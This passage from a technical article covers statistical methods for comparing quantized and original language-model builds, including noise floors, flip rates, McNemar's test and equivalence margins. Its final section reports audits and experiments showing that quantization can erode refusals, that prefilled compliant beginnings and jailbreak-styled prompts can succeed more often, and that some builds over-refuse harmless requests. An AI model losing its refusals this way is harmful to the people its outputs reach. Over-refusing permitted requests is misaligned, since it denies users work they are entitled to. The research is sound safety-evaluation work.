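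This figure combines the first two sources of variation. To separate them, let *pᵢ* be the probability that the build answers question *i* correctly when it samples. With *n* questions and *K* runs of each, the variance of the average score is

*V*/*n* + *W*/(*nK*),

where *V* is the variance of *pᵢ* between questions and *W* is the average of *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*). For example, the build might always solve 140 of the 200 questions, never solve 20, and solve the other 40 half the time. Its average is still 80%, with *V* = 0.11 and *W* = 0.05.

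| Source of error | Standard error, 1 run | Standard error, 10 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of questions | 2.3 points | 2.3 points |
| Random decoding | 1.6 points | 0.5 points |
| Both together | 2.8 points | 2.4 points |

Repeated runs reduce only the second source, so an evaluator needs more questions to reduce the first. Treating the ten runs as 2,000 independent questions would give a standard error of 0.9 points, which is far too small. For a claim about these 200 questions alone, the first row doesn't apply, and ten runs reduce the standard error to half a point.

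Numerical variation is easiest to measure with greedy decoding, which makes no random draws. If the evaluator holds the prompts and settings fixed, any difference between repeated runs of one build must come from the arithmetic. The same formula applies, with *pᵢ* now the share of these runs in which the build answers question *i* correctly. The runs should include whatever would vary in normal use, such as restarts, request order and load. If they all use the same idle server, *W* may be zero, but that would be weak evidence about a busy server.

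With sampling, numerical variation is hard to distinguish from random decoding, because a tiny change in a probability can alter which token the software draws, and the rest of the run is then in effect a new random draw, even with the same seed. Yuan and colleagues also ran their models at a temperature of 0.7, in six combinations of GPU count and batch size. Across these settings, the standard deviation of the Qwen-based reasoning model's accuracy in BF16 was 1.7 points with 16 answers to each AIME question and 0.4 points with 64.

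Random decoding alone could produce this much spread, although Yuan and colleagues attribute it largely to limited numerical precision. The model solved about 55% of the problems. If each answer independently had a 55% chance of being correct, the standard deviation of the score would be 2.3 points with 16 answers per question and 1.1 with 64. The actual standard deviations should be lower, because the model answers some questions correctly almost always or almost never. There is no sign in the results that any of the six settings made the model better or worse.

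An evaluator can look for such an effect by running several seeds in each of several settings. If the average scores differ between settings by more than expected from the variation between seeds, the setting has a systematic effect on the score. If they don't, the evaluator can pool the runs and report one mean with an error bar.

### Choosing a method

| Method | What it achieves | Drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
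| One request at a time, without cache reuse | In Patodiya's tests, exact repetition with ordinary kernels | Slow, and unlike normal use of a server |
| Deterministic mode | One request gives one answer, whatever the load | Slower; not available for every model and engine; tied to one set of kernels |
| FP32 arithmetic or LayerCast | Far fewer flips, even when the type or number of GPUs changes | Slower and needs more memory; replaces the arithmetic that most users run |
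| Repeated sampling | An average with an error bar, in the format people actually use | Many more runs; single answers still vary |

The choice of mode depends on the claim being tested. A deterministic mode is best for studying single answers. When an evaluator compares two builds in this mode, every difference comes from the change of build, including any change of kernels that comes with it, so there are no random flips to subtract.

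FP32 suits questions about a model's weights, but it can hide the instability of a quantized build. In Patodiya's experiment, expanding the 4-bit weights and running them through more precise kernels removed most of the instability that users of the 4-bit file would experience.

For a rate such as accuracy or refusal, repeated sampling is usually the most informative method, because it also shows how much the rate varies between runs. Yuan and colleagues recommend it whenever the budget allows, and recommend reporting mean accuracy, average answer length and error bars. For a single greedy run, they recommend FP32.

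### Repeatable with each kernel, different between them

A result produced in a deterministic mode can still change under another engine or kernel, which may use different arithmetic. In *The Integer Alibi*, Chen (2026) investigated why the two 8-bit kernels never produced the same text as each other on a small Qwen3 model, even though each repeated its own output.

The kernels multiply 8-bit integers and add the products as 32-bit integers. Integer addition is exact in any order as long as the total fits, and Chen confirmed that it did, so the order of addition could not explain the disagreement. The difference arises afterwards, when the kernel multiplies the total by one scale for the weights and another for the activations, then rounds to BF16. One kernel can apply the scales one after the other, while another multiplies them together first. When Chen gave both kernels identical inputs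 from each of the model's 196 linear layers, their outputs never differed by more than one BF16 step, but these differences were enough to change every text.

Chen then rounded the weight scales to powers of two. Multiplying by a power of two changes only a number's exponent, so the order of the two multiplications no longer matters. The kernels now agreed exactly in all 196 layers and on all 16 texts in the larger of two comparisons. *Deterministic LLM Inference Across GPU Kernels* (2026) reports that builds quantized with such scales from the start had perplexity between 0.28% lower and 0.48% higher than with ordinary scales. But power-of-two scales make the result invariant only across those two kernels, and changing the scales creates a new build.

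A result can stay the same across hardware and still depend on another part of the setup, such as the decoding method. With greedy decoding in FP32, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 43.3% on AIME in all 12 of Yuan and colleagues' settings. When they sampled at a temperature of 0.7, also in FP32, its average accuracy was between 53% and 56%.

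## Measuring the quantization effect against the noise floor

Once an evaluator knows how much a build's answers vary between runs, they can compare the quantized build with its original. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) showed in *Accuracy is Not All You Need* that accuracy alone is a poor measure of the difference. They compared six quantization schemes with the 16-bit originals on seven benchmarks, including MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and university subjects. Accuracy changed by at most 2 points, but up to 13.6% of answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Many answers changed this way with every scheme except one that kept 8-bit weights and 16-bit activations.

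The gains nearly matched the losses, even though any change to a right answer makes it wrong and a wrong answer to a four-option question can change to another wrong one. Dutta and colleagues attribute this to wrong answers changing more often, because they tend to have narrower margins. In one 4-bit version of Llama2-70B-chat, 5.0% of the right answers on MMLU changed, compared with 13.2% of the wrong ones. If the original model got 60% of the questions right, the quantized one would lose 3.0 points, and wrong answers to 5.3% of all questions would change. If between a third and a half of those changed to the right option, the model would gain back 1.8 to 2.6 points.

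Dutta and colleagues argue that flips show damage that accuracy scores don't. Their main evidence is MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part conversations that GPT-4 graded out of ten. Llama2-70B-chat scored 7.43 at 16 bits and between 6.80 and 7.23 after quantization. Some smaller models scored higher after quantization, which Dutta and colleagues attribute to noise in GPT-4's grading. The same noise may account for part of the losses. They acknowledge that flips are "only a warning" and may not lead to visibly worse results.

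### How FP8 can be lossless and still change answers

A year later, Kurtić and colleagues concluded from more than 500,000 evaluations that FP8 is "effectively lossless" for Llama-3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. They based this on average scores, which for the FP8 builds were 99.3% to 100.1% of the originals' on an older group of benchmarks and 99.9% to 101.2% on a harder one. In a summary for developers, Red Hat wrote that the quantized models "on average, show no discernible differences" from the originals. Similar averages do not show whether a quantized model and its original answered the same questions correctly. The wording of the answers did change. On a scale where 1 means that two texts use the same words, the FP8 builds' chat answers scored 0.66 to 0.75 against the originals'.

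In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) compared some of Red Hat's builds with the originals question by question. They ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 25,282 benchmark questions in BF16, then changed one thing at a time. The first four changes in the table should make no difference in exact arithmetic.

| Change from the first BF16 run | Accuracy (points) | Answers that changed between right and wrong |
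|---|---|---|
| Same command again | +0.02 | 1.3% |
| transformers instead of vLLM | +0.08 | 2.8% |
| One GPU instead of eight | +0.01 | 2.4% |
| A100 instead of H100 GPUs | +0.14 | 2.7% |
| FP8 build | +0.04 | 8.7% |
| FP8 build with activation scales computed during the run | −0.05 | 7.6% |
| Original weights, FP8 cache and attention | −0.79 | 9.0% |
| 4-bit weights | −1.73 | 12.6% |

The FP8 builds had no detectable effect on accuracy, yet they changed about 8% of the results, roughly three to seven times as many as the harmless changes did. Both findings hold because "lossless" describes the overall accuracy rate, which can stay the same even when individual results change.

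The flip rate is also a poor measure of how much accuracy a build loses. Storing the cache in FP8 produced only slightly more flips than the first FP8 build, but about 200 more of them were losses than gains, a difference that would arise by chance about once in 60,000 tries. Kurtić and colleagues left the cache out of their study, so their conclusion does not cover this case. On the 70-billion-parameter model, an INT8 build and an FP8 cache each changed 4.18% of results, but the INT8 build lost 0.61 points of accuracy while the FP8 cache lost 0.29.

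Kübler and colleagues conclude that evaluators should test accuracy instead of setting a limit on flips. They argue that flips also occur without quantization, so there is no principled value to expect when nothing is wrong. This argument is good for claims about accuracy but weaker for claims about individual answers, because a flip affects someone who relies on a particular decision even if another user's answer improves. Evaluators can also obtain the missing reference value by measuring a noise floor or by using a deterministic mode, in which the floor is zero.

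### Two decision models in three engines

Blagojevich and Sunderland measured noise floors for two Cloudflare models, Clef-flash with 9 billion parameters and Clef with 27 billion. These models choose one option from a fixed list, for example which of 77 intentions a bank customer's message expresses. They generate no text, so one flipped token can't change the rest of a long answer.

The comparison used the first 200 questions from each of 12 public tasks, or 2,400 decisions, on one NVIDIA GB10 computer. Blagojevich and Sunderland counted a flip whenever the top option changed, even from one wrong answer to another. Dutta and colleagues did not count changes between wrong answers. Including these would have raised their multiple-choice flip rates by roughly 20 to 40%, so flip rates from different studies are not directly comparable.

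| What changed | Clef-flash: flips | Clef: flips |
|---|---|---|
| Restart of llama.cpp, BF16 | 0 | 0 |
| Restart of vLLM, BF16 | 0 | 4 |
| Restart of vLLM, FP8 | 5 | 0 |
| Restart of vLLM, NVFP4 | 20 | 22 |
| transformers to llama.cpp, BF16 | 6 | 16 |
| transformers to vLLM, BF16 | 8 | 13 |
| Batch size 1 to 8, BF16 | 8 | 15 |
| Different kernel for one type of layer, BF16 | 10 | 14 |
| BF16 to Q8_0, in llama.cpp | 21 (0.88%) | 25 (1.04%) |
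| BF16 to FP8, in vLLM | 51 (2.12%) | 39 (1.62%) |
| BF16 to Q4_K_M, in llama.cpp | 139 (5.79%) | 84 (3.50%) |
| BF16 to NVFP4, in vLLM | 139 (5.79%) | 136 (5.67%) |

Between 0 and 0.92% of decisions changed without quantization or with only a restart. The effect in the kernel row is the easiest to overlook, because the version of transformers that Blagojevich and Sunderland used selected a kernel based on which optional packages were installed, without showing which one. Installing an unrelated program could therefore change 10 to 14 decisions.

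All the 4-bit effects clearly exceeded every other source of flips. The 8-bit effects did so in 29 of 32 comparisons, and the three exceptions all involved Q8_0. For example, Q8_0 changed 21 of Clef-flash's decisions, while restarting the NVFP4 server changed 20.

Blagojevich and Sunderland made five predictions before analysing any quantization results, and two of them failed. They expected FP8 to change no more decisions than a BF16 restart, but on Clef-flash FP8 changed 51 and the restart changed none. They also expected a change of engine to matter at least as much as 8-bit quantization, but the engine changes flipped 6 and 8 decisions while the 8-bit builds flipped 21 and 51. Both predictions also failed on Clef, although the counts there for the switch to llama.cpp (16 flips) and Q8_0 (25) were too close to separate.

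Blagojevich and Sunderland found a small engine effect using one fixed prompt format and no generated text. Their result is therefore consistent with the 16.6-point gap that Pape and colleagues traced mainly to prompt and decoding faults.

### The count was steadier than the items

The restart floor depended on the build and the model. On Clef-flash it rose from 0 flips at BF16 to 5 at FP8 and 20 at NVFP4, but on Clef the counts were 4, 0 and 22. A floor measured on the BF16 server would therefore have been too low for the NVFP4 server.

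Blagojevich and Sunderland then started Clef's FP8 and NVFP4 servers a third time. Compared with the BF16 original in transformers, the three NVFP4 instances flipped 137, 139 and 137 decisions, and the three FP8 instances flipped 33 each. Judging by these totals alone, a restart seemed to make little difference.

But the first NVFP4 instance differed from each of the other two on 22 decisions. If, for each of the 22 differences between the first two instances, only one instance matched the original, then 10 of the first instance's 137 flips disappeared in the second and 12 new ones appeared. The number of flips was repeatable to within two, even though the flipped decisions changed. An evaluator who published a list of flipped decisions after one run would therefore include some that would not flip again after a server restart.

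The second and third instances differed on only 4 decisions. The first instance compiled its computation from scratch and worked through the complete task files, while the later two loaded the compiled version and processed only the 2,400 questions. Blagojevich and Sunderland could not determine which difference mattered. An evaluator who ran only the later two instances would have put the noise floor at 4 flips instead of 22.

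These results come from one model family and one kind of hardware, and most of the restart floors come from a single pair of runs. Each vLLM server handled 16 requests at a time, so the restart figures include the effects of different batches. The 2,400 questions are not a random sample, and they weight every task equally regardless of size, which alone would raise the flip rates by about 30% compared with the full set of 31,275 questions.

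On the full set, Clef's NVFP4 build, the least faithful of its builds, chose a different answer from the unquantized Clef on 4.8% of questions. The unquantized Clef-flash, a related model, differed from the unquantized Clef on 13.3%, nearly three times as many.

### Restarted servers and reordered requests

Unlike the Clef study, Rane's test of vLLM's batch-invariant mode, described earlier, required the model to write out its answers. The 3,380 questions came from GSM8K, MATH500, MMLU and two programming benchmarks. Rane counted a flip when the final grade changed between right and wrong.

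Rane ran the reference configuration five times in vLLM, three times as a plain restart and twice with the same requests in a different order. Rane then changed one feature at a time. Seven of these changes should leave greedy output unchanged in exact arithmetic: prefix caching, splitting long prompts into pieces, a lower limit on simultaneous requests, running without CUDA graphs, and three kinds of speculative decoding. The last two configurations used FP8 weights and an FP8 cache.

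| Configuration | Flips, default kernels | Flips, batch-invariant kernels |
|---|---|---|
| Restart | 1.38% | 0 |
| Requests in a different order | 1.72% | 0 |
| The seven features | 1.47% to 1.78% | 0 |
| FP8 weights | 3.38% | 3.43% |
| FP8 cache | 3.36% | 3.91% |

Rane's registered test compared each of the seven features with the restart floor, and three exceeded it. Both runs that changed only the order of requests also exceeded it. None of the seven features had a detectable effect when measured against these reordered runs, which give a more realistic floor because the order of requests changes constantly on a busy server.

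The batch-invariant runs confirmed this, because the seven features changed nothing in those runs. The FP8 flips remained, so they came from the lower precision.

With the default kernels, these flips barely changed accuracy because they nearly cancelled out. Compared with one reference run, the FP8 cache turned 63 wrong answers right and 61 right answers wrong. This seems to conflict with the 0.79-point loss that Kübler and colleagues found with an FP8 cache, but they tested different models, and Rane's test was much smaller. In the batch-invariant runs, the cache lowered accuracy by 0.47 points, with a 90% interval from a loss of 1.02 to a gain of 0.11, so a loss of 0.79 is still possible.

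The results also depended on the type of question. On MMLU, where answers are short, the seven features flipped at most 0.41% of results, while the FP8 weights and cache flipped about 2.6% each. On MATH500, where solutions are long, the seven features flipped 4.5% to 6.5%, and FP8 raised this only to about 7%. Questions with short answers are therefore better for detecting an effect of precision, although they can't show what happens in long answers.

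All of this comes from one small model on one consumer GPU, with a single run of each altered configuration.

### Why subtracting the floor can mislead

Subtracting the noise floor from the flip rate would have missed about half of the effect of FP8 weights. With batch-invariant kernels, where the noise floor was zero, switching to FP8 weights flipped 3.43% of results. Without those kernels, the flip rate was 3.38% and the noise floor was 1.72%, so subtraction would have put the effect at only about 1.7 points.

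The noise model from earlier may explain this. The flip rate is roughly proportional to the size of the disturbance, and independent disturbances partly cancel. Their standard deviations combine as the square root of the sum of squares, so separate flip rates of 3.43% and 1.72% should give a combined rate of √(3.43² + 1.72²) = 3.8%, not the 5.2% from adding them. Rane's figure of 3.38% is lower still, so the model isn't exact, but its prediction is closer than the sum.

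Flips from separate changes were not additive in the Clef study either. Moving Clef-flash from BF16 to FP8 within vLLM changed 51 decisions. Comparing the same FP8 build with the BF16 original in transformers gave 47, even though this comparison also changes the engine. It is therefore better to report both the flip rate and the floor than only their difference, which can show that an effect exists but tends to understate its size.

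### Why one pair of runs is not enough

Rane also built an automatic check for changes to a server. It fails a configuration if the flip rate exceeds the floor by clearly more than 0.5 points, or if accuracy fails a separate test. Rane tested the check by treating each of the three plain restarts in turn as a new configuration and using the other two to set the floor. Since nothing had changed, all three should have passed.

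The second restart failed because its flip rate was 0.96 percentage points above the noise floor. The floor was 0.74%, the rate at which the first and third restarts differed (25 questions). The second restart differed from the first on 62 questions and, judging by the average of the three pairs, from the third on 53. Its flip rate was therefore (62 + 53) / 2 = 57.5 questions, or 1.70%.

All three runs came from the same configuration, and the check happened to use the pair that differed least as its standard. Rane recommends doing at least three reference runs and including every pair in the noise floor. On a server with ordinary kernels, some of the runs should process the requests in a different order. With batch-invariant kernels, every unchanged configuration passed.

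### McNemar's test

To find out whether accuracy itself has shifted, an evaluator needs to look only at the questions on which one build was right and the other wrong. Let *b* be the number that got worse after quantization and *c* the number that got better. If quantization has no effect on accuracy, each of these flips is equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The psychologist Quinn McNemar proposed the following statistic in 1947:

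(*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*)

When there is no real shift, this statistic exceeds 3.84 only about 5% of the time. With few flips, it is better to calculate the exact probability from the binomial distribution, as for coin tosses.

On the full set of 31,275 questions, Clef's Q4_K_M build got 436 answers wrong that the original had got right, and 430 right that the original had got wrong. The statistic is 6² / 866 = 0.04, so there is no sign of a shift. For Clef-flash's NVFP4 build, the counts are 769 and 472, and the statistic is 297² / 1,241 = 71. A difference that large would almost never arise by chance. The net loss of 297 questions lowers accuracy by 0.95 percentage points.

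The standard error of the change in accuracy is about √(*b* + *c*) / *n*, where *n* is the number of questions. For the Q4_K_M build, it is √866 / 31,275, or 0.09 points. Treating the two builds' scores as independent would give 0.30 points. The paired standard error is smaller because most questions are easy for both builds or hard for both.

Flips caused by restarts or batching usually need no separate correction in this test. They are about as likely to make a wrong answer right as a right answer wrong, so they add about equally to *b* and *c* and widen the interval. The noise floor matters mainly when the claim is about the number of flips.

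A build can still lose accuracy on one task when its total barely changes. Kübler and colleagues tested a build of Llama-3.1-8B with 8-bit weights on six benchmarks. Accuracy over all the questions fell by 0.11 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.21). A test of the worst benchmark, adjusted for having chosen it from six, gave p = 0.014. The adjustment is important because testing many differences makes it likelier that some will look real by chance. Blagojevich and Sunderland give 96 separate intervals for the effect of a build on a task, and only one shows a clear gain, for Clef-flash in Q4_K_M on questions about contracts. Chance alone would be expected to produce two or three such gains even if quantization had no effect.

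### Equivalence margins

McNemar's test can detect a shift but can't rule one out. To claim that two builds are equally accurate, an evaluator has to set an equivalence margin, the largest acceptable difference, and then rule out larger differences. The usual procedure, two one-sided tests, requires the 90% interval for the change to lie entirely within the margin. Kaya applied this rule to refusals.

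The next table applies both tests to four of Blagojevich and Sunderland's builds, with a margin of 1 point. The intervals use the standard error from the previous section.

| Build | Got worse | Got better | Change in accuracy (90% interval) | McNemar's test | Within 1 point? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clef-flash Q8_0 | 83 | 82 | 0.00 (−0.07 to +0.06) | No detectable shift | Yes |
| Clef Q4_K_M | 436 | 430 | −0.02 (−0.17 to +0.14) | No detectable shift | Yes |
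| Clef-flash FP8 | 193 | 129 | −0.20 (−0.30 to −0.11) | Shift | Yes |
| Clef-flash NVFP4 | 769 | 472 | −0.95 (−1.13 to −0.76) | Shift | Not established |

The FP8 build is less accurate than its original, but the loss is small enough to meet the 1-point margin. The NVFP4 build does not meet that margin but would easily meet one of 2 points. An evaluator who chose the margin after seeing the results could therefore make the NVFP4 build pass or fail.

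In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) reports that researchers rarely choose a margin in advance. None of the 16 published equivalence claims in the audit stated one. Singh calls these claims poorly supported but does not call any of them false.

Singh also gives a formula for the number of questions required. If *d* is the share of questions on which exactly one build is right and *m* is the margin, then

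*n* = 6.18 × *d* / *m*²

gives an 80% chance of establishing equivalence when the builds really are equally accurate. The constant is the square of 1.645 + 0.842, the values of the normal distribution for the 5% error rate and the 80% chance. On MMLU, a typical *d* in published results was 0.14, so a margin of 2 points requires about 2,160 questions. A margin of 1 point requires four times as many. If the builds differ slightly in accuracy, the number is higher still.

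The number of questions needed depends on how often results flip, not on how hard the questions are. GPQA is harder than MMLU, but its flip rate *d* was typically only 0.048, so about 750 questions would be enough. A test on GPQA Diamond's 198 questions can establish equivalence only to within about 4 points.

Singh applied these tests to 1,707 published comparisons between a compressed model and its original. The median share of results that flipped was about five times the median change in accuracy. The two scores were identical in 145 comparisons, but some individual results had changed in 128 of these.

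A subset of 309 comparisons came from Red Hat's quantized versions of Llama 3.1, the family that Kurtić and colleagues studied. Task by task, 17% of these met a margin of 2 points, 6% showed a detectable shift, and about 78% did neither. These figures include 4-bit and INT8 builds as well as FP8, and many of the tasks were small. The evidence for "effectively lossless" comes from many tasks taken together. Most single tasks are too small to confirm it, so these results don't show that it is wrong.

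Kübler and colleagues suggest a way to run large tests with less compute. They ran the original model ten times with sampling on the 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. On 5,604 questions, the result was the same every time. The remaining questions contained 86% of the flips in a 4-bit build and 89% of those caused by an FP8 cache. These questions are suitable for detecting a shift, but their flip rate and accuracy differ from the full benchmark's, so a margin set for the full benchmark doesn't apply to them.

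### The comparison procedure

Before running either build, the evaluator writes down the margin, the tests and the source of the noise floor. The evaluator then calculates the number of questions with Singh's formula, taking *d* from a pilot run or earlier results on the same benchmark.

Both builds run in the same engine, with the prompts and decoding settings already aligned. *The Illusion of Equivalency* (Rababah, Qamar and colleagues, 2026) illustrates what can happen when the baseline is not comparable. On ARC, a set of school science questions, the unquantized Llama-3.1-8B scored 81.1%, the Q8_0 version 64.2% and the Q4_K version 64.5%. Going from 8 bits to 4 barely changed the score, so rounding is an unlikely explanation for a loss of 17 points between 16 and 8 bits. A different engine or scoring method for the baseline would explain it better. Running a 16-bit file through the same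 engine and scoring code as the quantized files would show whether rounding caused the loss.

Running builds in the same engine does not protect against a fault that affects only one of them. Kübler and colleagues saw Llama-3.3-70B fall from 57% to 18% with 4-bit weights in vLLM. When they checked some of the results in transformers, the loss was much smaller, so they suspect a bug in vLLM. A surprisingly large effect therefore needs checking in a second engine before anyone attributes it to the weights.

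Next, the evaluator measures the noise floor. If a deterministic mode works for both builds, and a restart and a reordered run confirm that the floor is zero, one run of each build is enough. Otherwise, the evaluator runs each build at least three times, restarting the server each time and changing the request order in some runs. The report should give the flip rate for every pair of runs, or at least the average and the largest. It should also name the kernels, since an update may change which ones are used.

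The evaluator then checks that both builds received the same questions and pairs the results by question. Singh found published comparisons in which the original and the quantized model had no questions in common. The evaluator must also use identical grading code for both builds. In another of Singh's tests, changing only the rule for extracting the final answer from the same text raised a model's GSM8K score from 23.2% to 56.6%.

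A flip can go from right to wrong, from wrong to right, or from one wrong answer to another. All three count towards the flip rate, but only the first two affect accuracy. It's best to count flips directly. Rababah and colleagues instead measured the share of questions that both builds answered correctly, which was at most 68.2%, and took the remaining 31.8% as the flip rate. But that remainder includes questions that both builds got wrong. For Mistral-7B on ARC, the original was right on 80.8% of the questions and its Q6_K version on 71.0%, so 12.6% of answers went from right to wrong and 2.8% from wrong to right. Together, these changes make up 15.4%, about half of the reported figure.

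The evaluator then applies McNemar's test to the counts, calculates the interval for the change in accuracy and compares that interval with the margin. For the flips, Blagojevich and Sunderland recommend reporting the ratio of the quantization effect to a named floor. Naming the floor is essential because the choice can change the ratio several-fold. Clef-flash's 51 flips in FP8 are 10.2 times the number from restarting the same FP8 server, but only 2.55 times the number from restarting the NVFP4 one. In llama.cpp, restarts changed nothing, so there is no ratio and the evaluator can report only the two counts.

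## Testing whether a shift in refusal belongs to the model or to one build

An evaluator can compare two builds' refusals the same way as their correct answers, by counting the requests that only one build refused. But there is no answer key for refusals, so a person or a program has to judge whether each reply is a refusal. The results of published audits conflict on whether quantization makes refusals rarer, more common or neither.

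### Audits with conflicting results

Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested six models of about 1 to 8 billion parameters in up to seven GGUF formats, and in AWQ and GPTQ at 4 bits, making 51 combinations in all. In seven of the eleven AWQ and GPTQ builds, the refusal rate fell by 12 to 68 percentage points, although a measure of text quality fell by less than 2 points or rose. With Q4_K_M, the judged refusal rate never changed by more than 2.73 points.

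The losses of 12 to 68 points come from a program that looks for typical refusal phrases, while the 2.73 points come from a language model, Gemma 3 12B, that judged the replies. In Gemma's judgments, the largest change was 56.8 points for an AWQ build and 51.4 for a GPTQ build, so the gap between the formats remains. Banterhearts' *Technical Report 134 v3* (2026), from a research project with the same 51 combinations, gives phrase-based refusal rates for Llama-3.2-1B of 93.6% at 16 bits, 90.5% in Q4_K_M and 25.5% in GPTQ.

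Prasad and Pal (2026), in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about AWQ. They tested nine models at 16 bits, at 8 bits with GPTQ and at 4 bits with AWQ, using six temperatures from 0 to 1. Six judge models labelled about 322,000 replies. For seven of the nine models, attacks succeeded no more often against the 4-bit builds than against the 16-bit originals. The clearest exception was SmolLM3-3B, already the weakest model, where the attack success rate rose from 18.5% to 36.0%.

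Kaya cites another audit, of 66 quantized variants, in which no method was consistently the safest. At 4 bits, a method called QUIK did best on a Llama model but poorly on a Mistral model, where AWQ did best.

Refusals can also disappear when the weights stay the same. In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026) kept the weights at 16 bits and quantized only the KV cache. They measured the share of a model's original refusals that turned into compliance. With a 4-bit cache, that share was 90.3% for Qwen-2.5-7B and 15.2% for Mistral-7B. Llama-3.1 and Gemma-2 kept most of their refusals until the cache was reduced to 2 bits, when they lost 58.1% and 91.8%. In vLLM, the Qwen model lost 30.3% of its refusals with an FP8 cache in the E5M2 layout and 7.1% in the more precise E4M3 layout.

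This measure doesn't count changes in the other direction, so it can show a loss even when the refusal rate hasn't changed. That makes small values hard to interpret, but it can't explain a loss of 90%. At 2 bits, the models often failed to tell safe requests from unsafe ones. Yi-9B refused 85.2% of safe prompts, up from 2.0%, and complied with 54.9% of the unsafe prompts it had previously refused.

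The audits also differ in how they checked for noise. Kadadekar reports no repeated runs of an unchanged build. The smallest change Banterhearts could reliably detect was 18.3 points, which is larger than the losses of the two Mistral-7B builds among the seven (12.3 and 15.9 points). Prasad and Pal measured how unstable decisions were under sampling. At a temperature of 1, their instability measure reached 53.0% for vulnerable models, even where the average rate had changed only modestly. Xu and colleagues found that a simulated 8-bit cache changed only 0.2% of the Qwen model's refusals. This is a useful noise floor for their other simulated results, but not for their vLLM results, because vLLM uses different kernels. Kaya's study has the most complete noise measurement and also tested why the audits might disagree.

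### A leaning model or a particular error

Refusal depends heavily on the first few tokens of a reply, so it may be easy to disturb. Any disturbance as large as 4-bit rounding may push a given model in the same direction. If so, the audits disagree because they tested different models, and the shift is a property of the model. Alternatively, the direction may depend on the particular rounding errors. Two 4-bit builds of one model could then shift in opposite directions, just as the two recipes in the six-weight example gave answers with opposite signs.

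These explanations make different predictions about what happens when every rounding error is reversed. Let *W* be the original weights, *E* the rounding errors and *R* the refusal rate. The change from *R*(*W*) to *R*(*W* + *E*) is the sum of two parts:

- the part that reverses with the error: [*R*(*W* + *E*) − *R*(*W* − *E*)] / 2
- the part that does not: [*R*(*W* + *E*) + *R*(*W* − *E*)] / 2 − *R*(*W*)

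Suppose a model refuses 80% of requests and its 4-bit build refuses 70%. If a build with the sign of every quantization error reversed refuses 90%, the entire shift depends on the sign of the errors. If it also refuses 70%, the model loses refusals with either sign. Random errors of the same size provide a second check, because their average effect on refusal should be close to zero unless the model tends to shift in one direction.

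### Two shifts with opposite signs

Kaya tested Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B with greedy decoding. The main 4-bit builds came from mlx-lm, a program for Apple computers. It rounds weights in groups of 64 and stores a scale and an offset for each group, which brings the total to 4.5 bits per weight.

In the first of two main tests, Kaya supplied the beginning of a compliant reply to each of 562 harmful requests and measured how often the model continued with harmful content. In the second, the models wrote their whole replies to 400 prompts styled as jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of refusing. A judge model, Qwen2.5-14B, labelled the content of every reply.

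The table gives the change in the share of harmful or compliant replies, in percentage points.

| Model | Supplied beginning, 8-bit | Supplied beginning, 4-bit | Own beginning, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | +0.7 | +6.2 | −2.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −1.2 | 0.0 | −10.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | −1.2 | −1.6 | +3.8 |

Only two of the 4-bit shifts were statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. Qwen2.5-3B's rate of harmful continuations rose from 18.0% to 24.2%, with continuations getting worse on 68 prompts and better on 33. Llama-3.2-3B's rate of compliance with the jailbreak prompts fell from 45.0% to 34.8%, with responses moving towards refusal on 54 prompts and towards compliance on 13.

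The noise checks make it unlikely that arithmetic noise caused these shifts. When Kaya regenerated 100 replies from the unchanged 16-bit weights of each of these two models, every token was the same. The 8-bit builds were a stricter control, because their small errors changed most of the texts but produced no significant shift in either main test. With a supplied beginning, 104 of Llama's 562 labels changed at 4 bits, but the overall rate did not change.

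The 4-bit Llama build refused plain, harmless requests about as often as the original did, but it refused 15.2% of harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, up from 9.5% for the original, so it is not simply safer. This comparison was exploratory, and it suggests that the build reacts more to the style of a prompt than to the harm in it.

Kaya found the Llama shift on a first set of 200 prompts, then tested it on the 400 new ones, where the drop shrank from 14.5 to 10.3 points. Qwen3-4B's apparent rise of 10.0 points on the first set shrank to 3.8 and was no longer significant after correction. An evaluator who searches many combinations of models and prompts for a shift will tend to pick those in which chance has exaggerated it, so the result needs to be checked on a second set of prompts.

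### Disturbances of the same size

To test whether the models tend to shift towards or away from refusal, Kaya made 16-bit files with artificial errors as controls. The six-weight example shows how these controls work. Rounding changed the weight 0.31 to 0.30, an error of −0.01, and 0.17 to 0.20, an error of +0.03.

- The reversed control changes the sign of every error, so the two weights become 0.32 and 0.14.
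- The shuffled controls keep the same errors but assign them to different weights in the same group.
- The Gaussian controls replace the errors with random numbers whose overall size in each row of weights is the same.
- The scaled controls multiply every error by a half or by two. With half the error, the two weights become 0.305 and 0.185.

Kaya also added the real rounding errors, unchanged, to the 16-bit weights. The resulting file contains essentially the same weights as the 4-bit build but runs through 16-bit kernels.

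| Change to the weights | Qwen2.5-3B, harmful continuations | Llama-3.2-3B, compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Actual 4-bit build | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Real errors in a 16-bit file | +4.8 | −10.7 |
| Reversed errors | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Shuffled errors (three builds) | +2.7, −1.8, +0.9 | −7.3, −1.0, −6.0 |
| Gaussian errors (three builds) | +2.0, +1.1, −2.5 | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 |
| Half the real errors | +2.7 | −5.8 |
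| Twice the real errors | +10.7 | −17.8 |

The second row shows that the rounded weights cause the shifts. In Patodiya's caching experiment, by contrast, the instability of a 4-bit build came mainly from its kernels. The check in the second row needed the full set of prompts. On the first 150, the 16-bit copy of the Qwen build shifted by 0.7 points and the real build by 4.7, but the difference was too uncertain to interpret.

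Before running these controls, Kaya registered a rule for interpreting them. A shift counts as the model's lean if the shuffled and Gaussian builds together move clearly in the same direction as the real build, and reversing the errors does not reverse the shift. It counts as specific to the rounding if the reversed build clearly moves the other way, or if the random builds show no clear average shift but the real build clearly differs from them.

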